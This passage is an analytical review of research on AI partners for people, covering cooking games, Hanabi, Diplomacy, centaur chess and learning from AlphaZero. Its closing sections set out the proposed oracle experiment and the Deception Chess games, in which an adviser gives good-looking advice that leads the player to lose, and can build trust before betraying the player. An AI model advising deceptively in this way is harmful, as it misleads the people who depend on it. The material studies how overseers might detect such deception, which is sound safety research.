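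Jha and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained one agent by self-play in kitchens randomly generated by a program that can create about 10¹⁷ of them, then tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those two kitchens. Carroll and colleagues' alternative explanation is therefore at least partly right, since experience of many situations can improve cooperation with people even if the agent trains only with itself.

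The agent scored lower than E3T, another method that uses no human data. E3T trains an agent through self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and uses a network to predict the partner's next action. But participants rated both the agent trained in many kitchens and a version with extra practice in the test kitchen as better partners than E3T. The agent collided with people less often and was better at getting out of their way. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people may have lowered its score, because an agent that adapts to a person with a poor strategy helps carry out that strategy.

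In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. In a test with 73 people, it scored higher than five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent of Jha and colleagues. None of the five was trained on human data, and E3T was not among them, so the result doesn't show which approach is best.

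The agent had also learned something like skill-compatibility. From its internal state, the researchers could tell better than chance whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of its training. When they applied the same method to human partners, the results roughly matched how much experience those partners said they had. In one position, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, because it could expect the partner to fill that pot. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to another pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

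Random starting points don't guarantee useful variety. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with artificial partners that did only part of the work. When the partner plated and served soups but never fetched onions, the paper's own agent put about five onions in the pot per game. A self-play agent put in none, and Fictitious Co-Play also kept to plating and did little when its partner was already doing it. Partners that are deliberately bad in different ways may be more useful. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with such partners and reports that the agents also coordinated well with 40 human players, although scores were generally lower with people than between artificial agents.

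### Conventions that an agent can't guess

The card game Hanabi depends much more on convention than kitchen work, which can be divided in only a few sensible ways. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The team can score up to 25 points but gets zero if it makes three mistakes. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human would immediately understand.

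Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared both approaches in this game. They built human stand-ins from more than 147,000 games on a website whose players share a large collection of conventions. Developers who enter the challenge may use only 3,079 of these games. The average scores with the stand-ins were:

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
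|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Trained with a human model | small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained with a human model | full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| The stand-ins themselves | full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Fictitious Co-Play did better than ordinary self-play but far worse than it did in the two-player cooking game, even though it practised with 144 versions of other agents. Random variation is unlikely to produce the conventions that a particular group of people has developed over years. In the three-player game, the agent trained with a human model did barely better than Fictitious Co-Play when the model was built from the small set of games. With the full set, it scored 7 points more.

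Off-Belief Learning needs no human games because it avoids inventing conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) explains that, at the method's first level, the agent interprets earlier actions as if the players had chosen them at random. The agent therefore learns almost nothing from a hint beyond its literal meaning, which any partner would understand. Later levels build on this shared starting point.

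The table probably overstates how well the agent trained on the full set performs, because its human model and the stand-ins learned from the same games. The stand-ins are also programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues name games with real people as the next step. Those people may care about more than the score. *The Convention Gap* mentions an earlier study in which people preferred a rule-based Hanabi partner to one trained by reinforcement learning, although the two scored similarly.

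### Alliances without words

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map, and they all give orders to their units at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players often need each other's help. In the "no-press" version they can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

An earlier program called DORA learned no-press Diplomacy entirely from self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player version, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly among six programs that played like humans. The learning method was the same, so the difference must come from what the full game requires of players, including cooperation.

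Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even unlimited computing power wouldn't solve this problem, because a game with cooperation can have many workable conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that invent a way of communicating among themselves have no reason to arrive at English. Starting self-play from a model of human play helps, but the researchers found that the agent still drifts away from human conventions as training continues.

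Their own agent, Diplodocus, uses a human model throughout its training. Its search, like the one described earlier for chess, penalizes departures from human play, but it draws the weight of the penalty, λ, from a range instead of fixing it. The agent therefore models some players as staying close to typical human moves and others as giving more weight to the result. It uses a low λ for its own moves, so it predicts human-like play from the others and searches for a strong response.

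Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by a rating similar to those used in chess.

The tournament shows that a human-aware agent can do very well among people in a game that requires cooperation. But it may not have succeeded only by cooperating well, since a program that can predict an ally can also choose the best moment to attack. The scoring rewards whoever comes out ahead. If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. A player with 12 centres whose rivals hold 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0 gets 52% of the points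 for 35% of the centres.

### The most accurate classifier as a teammate

Many AI systems give a recommendation that a person either accepts or replaces with her own judgement. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that developers should train such systems for the results that the person and the AI achieve together, even if this makes the AI itself slightly less accurate.

Let p(*x*) be the probability that the program is right about case *x*, and let *h* be the probability that the person would be right without it. The program's accuracy is the average of p(*x*). If the person always knows which of them is more reliable on each case, the team's accuracy is the average of max(p(*x*), *h*). Improving the program on cases where p(*x*) stays below *h* doesn't help the team, because the person decides those cases.

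Suppose program A is right 90% of the time in every type of case. Program B is always right in 70% of cases and right 60% of the time in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 88%. A person who is right 80% of the time should accept all of A's recommendations, so the team is right 90% of the time. B's mistakes are predictable, so with B she should take over the difficult cases. The team is then right 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% = 94% of the time, even though B is less accurate than A.

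Using classifiers trained on several real data sets, the paper found that the most accurate classifier may not lead to the best team performance. It calculated team performance for an assumed human decision-maker, given her skill and the penalty for mistakes, but real people first have to learn when they can trust the classifier.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of learning in online workers, who labeled objects as defective or not with recommendations from a program that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The program's errors followed a simple pattern, such as being wrong about all blue squares, but the workers had to discover the pattern themselves.

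After 75 of the 150 rounds, some groups received a new version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Teams improved when the new version made errors only where the old one had, but when it made new kinds of errors, they did worse than a group that kept the old version. The payments explain this drop. Someone who knows exactly when the old version fails earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round, while someone who accepts everything from the new one earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

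Ordinary training doesn't prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, as a developer might do when more data arrives. One classifier, which predicted deaths in hospital, improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the new version was right in only 40% of the cases the earlier version had got right. The researchers therefore added a penalty for new errors to the training objective, and found that classifiers could often become more compatible with their earlier versions with little loss of accuracy.

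The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and so may notice new errors sooner. Still, the experiment tests how real people react to a more accurate partner, which most of the chess experiments don't.

### Where the chess result holds

In all of these tasks, as in chess, the strongest player isn't always the best partner. The evidence from human participants is best for Overcooked and the labelling task, while the evidence against self-play in Hanabi and Diplomacy comes mainly from games with human-like programs. The finding doesn't hold for opponents in two-player zero-sum games. It may also fail where one team member can do most of the work, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why mixed teams did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag.

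It's less clear that a good partner has to learn from human data. That seems to depend on whether an agent can work out from the task itself what people might do. In a small kitchen game, training with varied artificial partners can prepare an agent for much of what people might do, though studies disagree on whether this works better than training on human data. Artificial partners can't teach an agent the conventions of a group of Hanabi players, so the agent must either learn these from many human games or rely on the literal meaning of hints.

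Chess has few conventions of this kind, but you can't tell from its rules which mistakes people make, and the seniors in the team games did badly when they expected the wrong mistakes. This suggests that human data is harder to replace in chess than in Overcooked. A direct test would train a senior with many different artificial juniors and then pair it with people, but the chess team experiments did not include such a test.

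These other tasks also provide little evidence about partners with very different levels of skill, so most of that evidence still comes from chess. Overcooked partners have roughly equal abilities, and their main problem is to stay out of each other's way and divide the work. In the chess team games, the senior was almost 2,000 rating points stronger than its junior.

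## What can a person add to or learn from a much stronger engine?

In the chess team games, the weaker partner always had to play some of the moves. Leela's team would have won more often if Leela had played every move. So whether a person can add anything to a much stronger engine depends on what one compares the pair with.

Let P(H) be the result the person gets alone, P(A) the result the AI gets alone, and P(H + A) the result they get together. The AI augments the person if

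P(H + A) > P(H)

and the two achieve synergy if

P(H + A) > max{P(H), P(A)}

so that the pair beats the better of its two members. Suppose a club player scores 30% against some opponent, an engine scores 95%, and the player scores 80% when she can consult the engine but makes the final choice herself. (These numbers are invented.) The engine has augmented her by 50 points, but the pair is 15 points worse than the engine alone.

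Narayanan and colleagues tested only for augmentation, since an engine would clearly win more games than a club player given one good move to start from. Noti and Chen found synergy when participants saw the algorithm's estimate exactly when it was better than their own, but no real program could pick out those cases perfectly.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player consults engines during the game. A human playing with an engine's help came to be known as a centaur. From 2005, freestyle tournaments also admitted teams of several people and several engines.

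*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes the division of labour people hoped for. The engine would calculate tactics and check for blunders, while the human would judge the position, suggest candidate moves and plan far ahead. In a 2010 account of these events, Kasparov claimed that the process of working together could itself be an advantage, and that a team could make up for weaker chess ability by coordinating its engines well.

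This claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal and comes from the recollections of the man who invented the format. A team that wins a freestyle tournament may have had a better process, but it may also have had faster computers or better luck. Showing that the people improved on their engines would require running the same engines alone, on the same hardware, against the same opponents.

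Better evidence comes from Krakowski and colleagues' 2023 comparison of conventional, centaur and engine tournaments, which Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise. Once engines were strong enough, a player's ordinary chess ability predicted the centaur's results less well. People could still affect the result, but less by finding good moves than by selecting, configuring and tuning engines skilfully. The comparison does not by itself show that a centaur beat the best engine of its time.

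A simple calculation shows why a person's contribution to the moves shrinks as engines improve. Suppose the engine chooses a bad move in a share *e* of positions. The person corrects a share *d* of these mistakes but also replaces a share *w* of the good moves with bad ones. Together they go wrong in a share

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

of positions, which is smaller than *e* only if

*e* > *w* / (*w* + *d*)

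Suppose a person catches half of the engine's mistakes and spoils 2% of its good moves. That person reduces errors only if the engine errs in more than about 3.8% of positions. If the engine errs in 10% of positions, the pair errs in 6.8%. If the engine errs in 1%, the pair errs in 2.5%, so the same person now adds errors. The person probably also catches a smaller share of a better engine's mistakes, because they are harder to see, and this raises the threshold further.

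Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in a much stronger engine's play an "asymmetric error channel", since the person has many chances to spoil a move and few to improve one. They add that people may still be valuable for setting the goal, choosing the tools or handling exceptions. In chess, however, the rules fix the goal, so little of that work remains during a game.

### How often researchers have tested for synergy

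Few chess studies have directly tested what a person can add to or learn from a much stronger engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 families of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026, where a family includes all versions of the same research. Sixty-three examined how a person or program selects a move. Only seven evaluated human-AI synergy or complementarity, and none of the 28 families that involved language models did.

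Even seven is an upper limit for synergy in the strict sense, because the classification didn't separate synergy from augmentation. A study could count if it showed that players improved with help, even if it didn't compare them with the engine alone. The number also depends on judgement, since nobody independently repeated the coding for the whole collection. But only large errors would change the conclusion that researchers have rarely tested for synergy in chess.

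There is much more evidence from other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. These contained 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

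| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
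| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Chess is unfavourable to such pairs for two reasons, because choosing a move means choosing between given options and because the AI is better at it than the person.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its recommendations. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

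The experiments behind these averages differ widely, and the collection leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance (*g* = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). The results are therefore stronger evidence against one common arrangement, in which the AI makes a complete decision and a person may overrule it, than against collaboration in general.

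Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same 74 papers and offers a possible reason. Most experiments didn't tell participants whether their decisions had been right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in experiments that gave this feedback and with negative synergy in those that didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

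### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

A person who learns from an engine might get better at spotting its mistakes, and would also play better without it. Much of what makes an engine strong, such as the number of positions it examines, may be impossible to teach. But AlphaZero may have ideas about chess that people lack and could use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They published the journal version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

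They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task. When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *z*. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, given by another list of numbers, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives *v* · *z*, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

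To find directions that matter for plans, Schut and colleagues used the record of AlphaZero's search. It contains the line of moves that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it examined and rejected. If the preferred line pursues some idea, the idea should be more strongly present along it than along a rejected line. For each concept, the researchers therefore solved the problem

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

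where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ come from the preferred and the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Keeping this sum small removes irrelevant detail, because most entries become zero. (If all of them did, *v* would satisfy the conditions without distinguishing the lines, so a useful solution has to separate them.) For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero considered about equally good, and added rejected lines that branched off a few moves later, to make accidental solutions less likely.

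They searched only in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, rated 75 points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas that decide such positions late in its training.

The researchers next tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan fitted the concept and divided them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final network on the training set, then counted how often the two agreed on the test set. A student trained on examples of the concept improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain did not come merely from having a stronger teacher.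 This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A second filter removed concepts that might already be familiar to people. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the positions in each set vary. They then tried to reconstruct each concept separately from each set's directions, using the same number from both. A concept passed only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate for every number of directions they tried. This eliminated another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

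A concept that passes the novelty filter isn't necessarily new to people, because the filter only compares it with human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may know an idea but seldom have the chance to play it, or may have rejected it for practical reasons.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were all current or former holders of world championship titles. First, each tried to solve puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Chance decided which puzzles came in the first and last phases. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, or even which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

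| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before instruction and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows why the moves are hard to find. White can develop a bishop to e3, a natural square, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where it provokes Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, though the detour looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before instruction and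 two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the improvement statistically significant. However, that standard error is too small for results made up of eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Treating the concepts as independent gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. That still suggests a real improvement, but with only four people the evidence is much weaker.

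The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Seeing AlphaZero's lines in the second phase may simply have taught the grandmasters that the obvious move was probably wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they expect players who routinely look for unusual ideas to be less affected. They had already made the right comparison with student programs, training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied such positions before solving the same final puzzles. Without this group, nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts.

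The experiment also can't show synergy. AlphaZero's moves define the correct answers, so AlphaZero alone would score 100% and no pair could do better. Ciancarini and Pareschi similarly point out that whenever the aim is for the person to improve, the AI has no comparable score, so only augmentation can be measured.

### How much do a chess network and a person have in common?

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human concepts can be accurately read from AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games. This overlap makes the grandmasters' progress less surprising, because it gives people a basis for learning AlphaZero's less familiar ideas, many of which seem to combine known elements in unusual ways.

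Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search, and tested whether they could detect six human concepts in its layers. One was the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away. In the early layers, their methods were up to about 85% accurate at telling whether a position involved a given concept. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

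Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant where the back-row pieces start in random order, making memorised openings useless. The best method's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. Early and late layers belong to the same player, so they can't show that stronger play requires concepts that are less human. That would require comparing networks of different strengths. Information about outposts may disappear in the late layers because those layers have to produce a move and the network has already used the information. The detection methods may also have missed some concepts. The most flexible of the three, a small neural network, was right only 57% to 67% of the time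 on ordinary positions, well below the simpler methods, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from.

### What Go players learned

The grandmasters had one short course of instruction, but professional Go players have had years to study programs far stronger than they are. No human has exceeded a rating of 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a human at 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it.

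A program this strong can also measure whether people are improving. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains a method in which the program evaluates each human move and the move it would have chosen itself. If the gap between the two shrinks, people are making better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* recounts that Choi and colleagues used this kind of measure and found that move quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

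*Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues that helps separate the effect of the new Go program from other possible reasons players improved after 2017. Players with access to the program improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. The comparison is imperfect because military service may also have left less time for practice, but the grandmaster study has no comparison of this kind.

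*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and keep using them. Copying alone would raise the measured quality of play, even if players understood no more than before, because the measure gives higher scores to moves the program rates highly.

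In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched the AI's best move and examined the rest. The quality of these moves also rose sharply after superhuman AI appeared, so exact copying can't explain the whole improvement. Players also made more historically new moves, and greater novelty was associated with better decisions, but the researchers leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement. Some of the moves that didn't match the AI's best could still be imitations, for example if a player remembered the program's second choice or applied a memorised pattern in a slightly different position.

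### Following a stronger player's reasoning

Both games provide evidence that experts can learn from programs they could never beat, and find moves they would previously have missed. This does not show that they followed the program's reasoning, because the grandmasters' scores depended only on their moves, and a player can find the right move for an incomplete reason. Their comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. One explained in detail how AlphaZero's queen move prepared a pawn advance that the player considered "not natural", but only after seeing the line.

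The conditions were also unusually favourable. The grandmasters had time to think, and a test of teachability had already eliminated most of the candidate concepts. Some of the eliminated concepts were probably useless or already known rather than too difficult, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's superiority people could learn. In the 2018 world championship game, by contrast, the computer's forced win came up by chance, and Svidler couldn't explain all of it even with the analysis in front of him.

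Club players may need other methods, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The grandmasters may have benefited from having to commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's. In the 12-week trial with chess-club members, those who could reveal the best move whenever they liked improved less than those who couldn't. Advice fitted to a player's current skill includes nothing too hard for her to follow, but for that reason it may teach her little.

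Every line the grandmasters studied was AlphaZero's best attempt at good play, so they could assume that a strange move had a good reason behind it and try to find that reason. Someone supervising a stronger system can't assume this. The experiment would have tested whether the grandmasters could supervise such a system if some of the lines had been plausible but wrong and they had been asked to pick them out.

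## Can a weaker player tell good advice from deceptive advice?

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment in which a player gets advice from a program that is far better at chess than she is and may be trying to make her lose.

The paper calls the program an oracle because it can affect the game only by sending messages. Some safety researchers have suggested confining the first very powerful AI systems in this way until people have checked their goals. In the chess version, the player is randomly assigned at the start either a friendly oracle, which always tries to help her win, or an anti-aligned one, which always tries to make her lose. She knows how likely each is but not which one she has. The paper gives a plan for building the oracles and describes what researchers could learn from them, but it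 contains no experiments.

### When is it worth listening?

Let *p* be the probability that the oracle is friendly. Suppose the player scores *b* on her own, *g* if she always obeys a friendly oracle and *d* if she always obeys a deceptive one. Blind obedience then beats ignoring the oracle if *pg* + (1 − *p*)*d* > *b*, which means

*p* > (*b* − *d*) / (*g* − *d*)

In an invented example, a weaker player expects to score 0.50 if she ignores the oracle, 0.95 if she obeys a friendly oracle and 0.05 if she obeys a deceptive one. She should obey if the oracle is more likely than not to be friendly. In a nearly lost position, those scores might be 0.10, 0.60 and 0, and she should obey even if the chance that the oracle is friendly is only 17%, because she has little left to lose.

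Miller and colleagues want *p* to be low enough that ignoring all advice beats obeying all of it. The player can then benefit from the advice only by telling good from bad. The most informative result would be the value of *p* below which she stops listening. Stopping at 40% would be worse news about handling a powerful untrusted AI than stopping at 20%. To see whether she listens, the experimenters would have her choose a move first, then let her keep it or switch to the oracle's.

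At first the player would also be a program, since the oracles would need to learn from millions of games. The player's opponent would be equally strong and would train separately, with no information about the oracles. People could take the player's place later.

### Why a deceiver has to understand people

Miller and colleagues argue that self-play like AlphaZero's wouldn't be enough to train an anti-aligned oracle for a human player. The oracle has to recommend a bad move at some point, but an obviously bad one would expose it. It needs moves that look good to the player but turn out badly later, and it would have to learn what looks good to people from human games or by playing them. The paper cites the original Maia study, which had some success in predicting blunders, as a sign that programs can learn this.

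A friendly oracle needs the same knowledge. The best move often looks odd to people, and a player who suspects deception may reject it, so the oracle may have to find strong moves that also look strong. It can't just tell the player that it's friendly, because a deceptive oracle would say that too.

Miller and colleagues compare two small games to examine whether a friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly. In the first, the player opens two of many doors, and the oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle can suggest the door with the great prize first. A deceptive oracle has no reason to do the same, because the trust it would gain is worth less than the prize it would give away. The first suggestion therefore reveals which kind of oracle the player has, unless friendly oracles are very rare.

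The second game adds a trap that goes off only if she opens its door second, and that harms her far more than the great prize helps her. A deceptive oracle now gains by first giving her the great prize to win her trust, so nothing a friendly oracle does can distinguish it from a deceptive one. Chess seems closer to the second game, because one bad move can undo many good ones. But a deceptive oracle that gives too much good advice at first may leave the player with a position she can win by herself.

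A record of good advice can be weak evidence that an oracle is friendly in such a game. Suppose an oracle has a 40% chance of being friendly, and a deceptive one would give sound advice on 95% of moves. After ten sound recommendations, the chance that it is friendly rises only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰), or about 53%.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In October 2023, Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposed a version with human advisers. Zane meant it to represent researchers who ask stronger AI systems how to make AI safe and get conflicting answers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game.

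The set-up requires three levels of skill. The player is the weakest, the opponent should beat the player every time, and the advisers should beat the opponent every time. One of the three advisers is honest and the other two want the player to lose. The player doesn't know which adviser is honest.

Zane banned engines because the advisers had to explain their own reasoning, and they couldn't explain an engine's. He also banned test games between advisers, because the player could have watched them to find out whom to trust, and Zane assumed that nobody could do that in the situation the game represents. A reader objected that the second ban has no clear boundary, since two advisers who argue about a line move by move are practically playing it out.

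| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | roughly 1500–1600 | roughly 1900 |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's verdict on the advisers | 70% sure that a liar was the honest one | Sure about one liar, unaware that there was a second |

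The ratings come from different systems, so one can compare them only loosely across the two games.

Alex judged the moves and didn't try to test the advisers. He avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He said that judging suggestions was much easier than finding good moves himself, and that he played better than he would have alone. But he was also lucky. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, supported a queen move that might have lost the game. One of the liars warned that the queen could get trapped, a worry he had invented to make Alex play something weaker. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real. Nine moves later, Zane suggested a sacrifice that he thought led to a simple win, but everyone found it too suspicious.

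The same liar had given mostly good advice, planning to betray Alex late in the game, but Komodo collapsed before he could. He thought 15 more moves would quite likely have been enough, and that the game therefore shows little about what a superhuman AI could do. Zane, who calls the result "an update in a hopeful direction", also doubts it would hold with a larger skill gap.

In the second game the gap was larger. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with Max and otherwise had to argue from general principles, so the honest one had more trouble justifying his suggestions. On move 22, a liar told Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time, made the capture and lost his queen on the next move.

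Max said afterwards that he had been sure this was the liar. He was right but still lost, while Alex won despite guessing wrong. Identifying the liar and making good decisions are different skills, and measuring only one of them would have given a misleading picture of both games.

Max was also unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers recommended. Readers disagreed about whether this spoils the test. One argued that preventing such errors is part of an honest adviser's job, since people who get advice from AI will also misunderstand things. Another replied that someone who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers.

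Zane ran only these two games, which differed in the player, the opponent, the advisers and the skill gap, so nobody can tell which difference decided the results. A reader also suggested dropping the rule that the opponent must be stronger than the player. Losing to a weaker opponent because of bad advice would be much clearer evidence of harm.

### Testing one decision at a time

A whole game gives the player many chances to learn whom to trust, because bad advice tends to lead to bad positions. Alex noticed who had recommended the moves that got him into trouble. One reader considered this unrealistic and suggested using single decisions that weak players find unclear but strong players agree on. Single decisions would also take less time and produce less noisy results.

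Three weeks after the first game, Willis (2023) published two positions of this kind in *AI debate*, writing the parts of both advisers himself. For the first position, readers could only read a finished debate. Three of them, rated about 1450 to 2100, explained their choices in detail, and all three picked the weaker move. The lowest-rated reader had first favoured the better move, but the adviser who recommended it defended it with a line too long for him to check, and he took this for deception. The difference between the two moves was fairly small, as Willis acknowledged, so choosing the weaker one wasn't a serious mistake.

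The difference was much larger in the second position, where readers could question both advisers. An engine valued the honest adviser's move at two pawns in the player's favour and the deceptive adviser's at two pawns against. One reader questioned both at length, decided with 75% confidence that the deceptive adviser was honest, and played its losing move. Two other moves he had considered on his own would have kept the game level. After seeing the engine's analysis, he still didn't understand why his choice lost, and he concluded that he had been "way overconfident".

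Here honest and deceptive advice both relied on lines that the reader couldn't check, so he had to go by which adviser sounded better. There were too few volunteers to show how often this happens, and Willis's skill at writing both kinds of advice affected the result. But the 1450-rated reader's reason for rejecting the better move does show that deception can harm even players who don't believe it, because players who expect lies also become suspicious of good advice they can't follow.

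### Engines that play for human mistakes

Odds chess offers evidence of what knowledge of human error can do against a player, without anyone having to build a deceptive oracle. The tricking in the chess team games worked against programs, but the opponents in this case are people, many of them grandmasters. In an odds game the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, and special versions of Leela now play this way against people online.

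An engine that starts a rook down is almost certainly lost against perfect play. If so, every move is worth 0, and the guarantee from zero-sum games gives it no reason to prefer any of them. Its choice still matters against people, because some moves leave the opponent a harder win than others. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a user's blog post on Lichess, points out that Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this makes its position objectively worse. Most people don't punish such moves, though a perfect opponent would.

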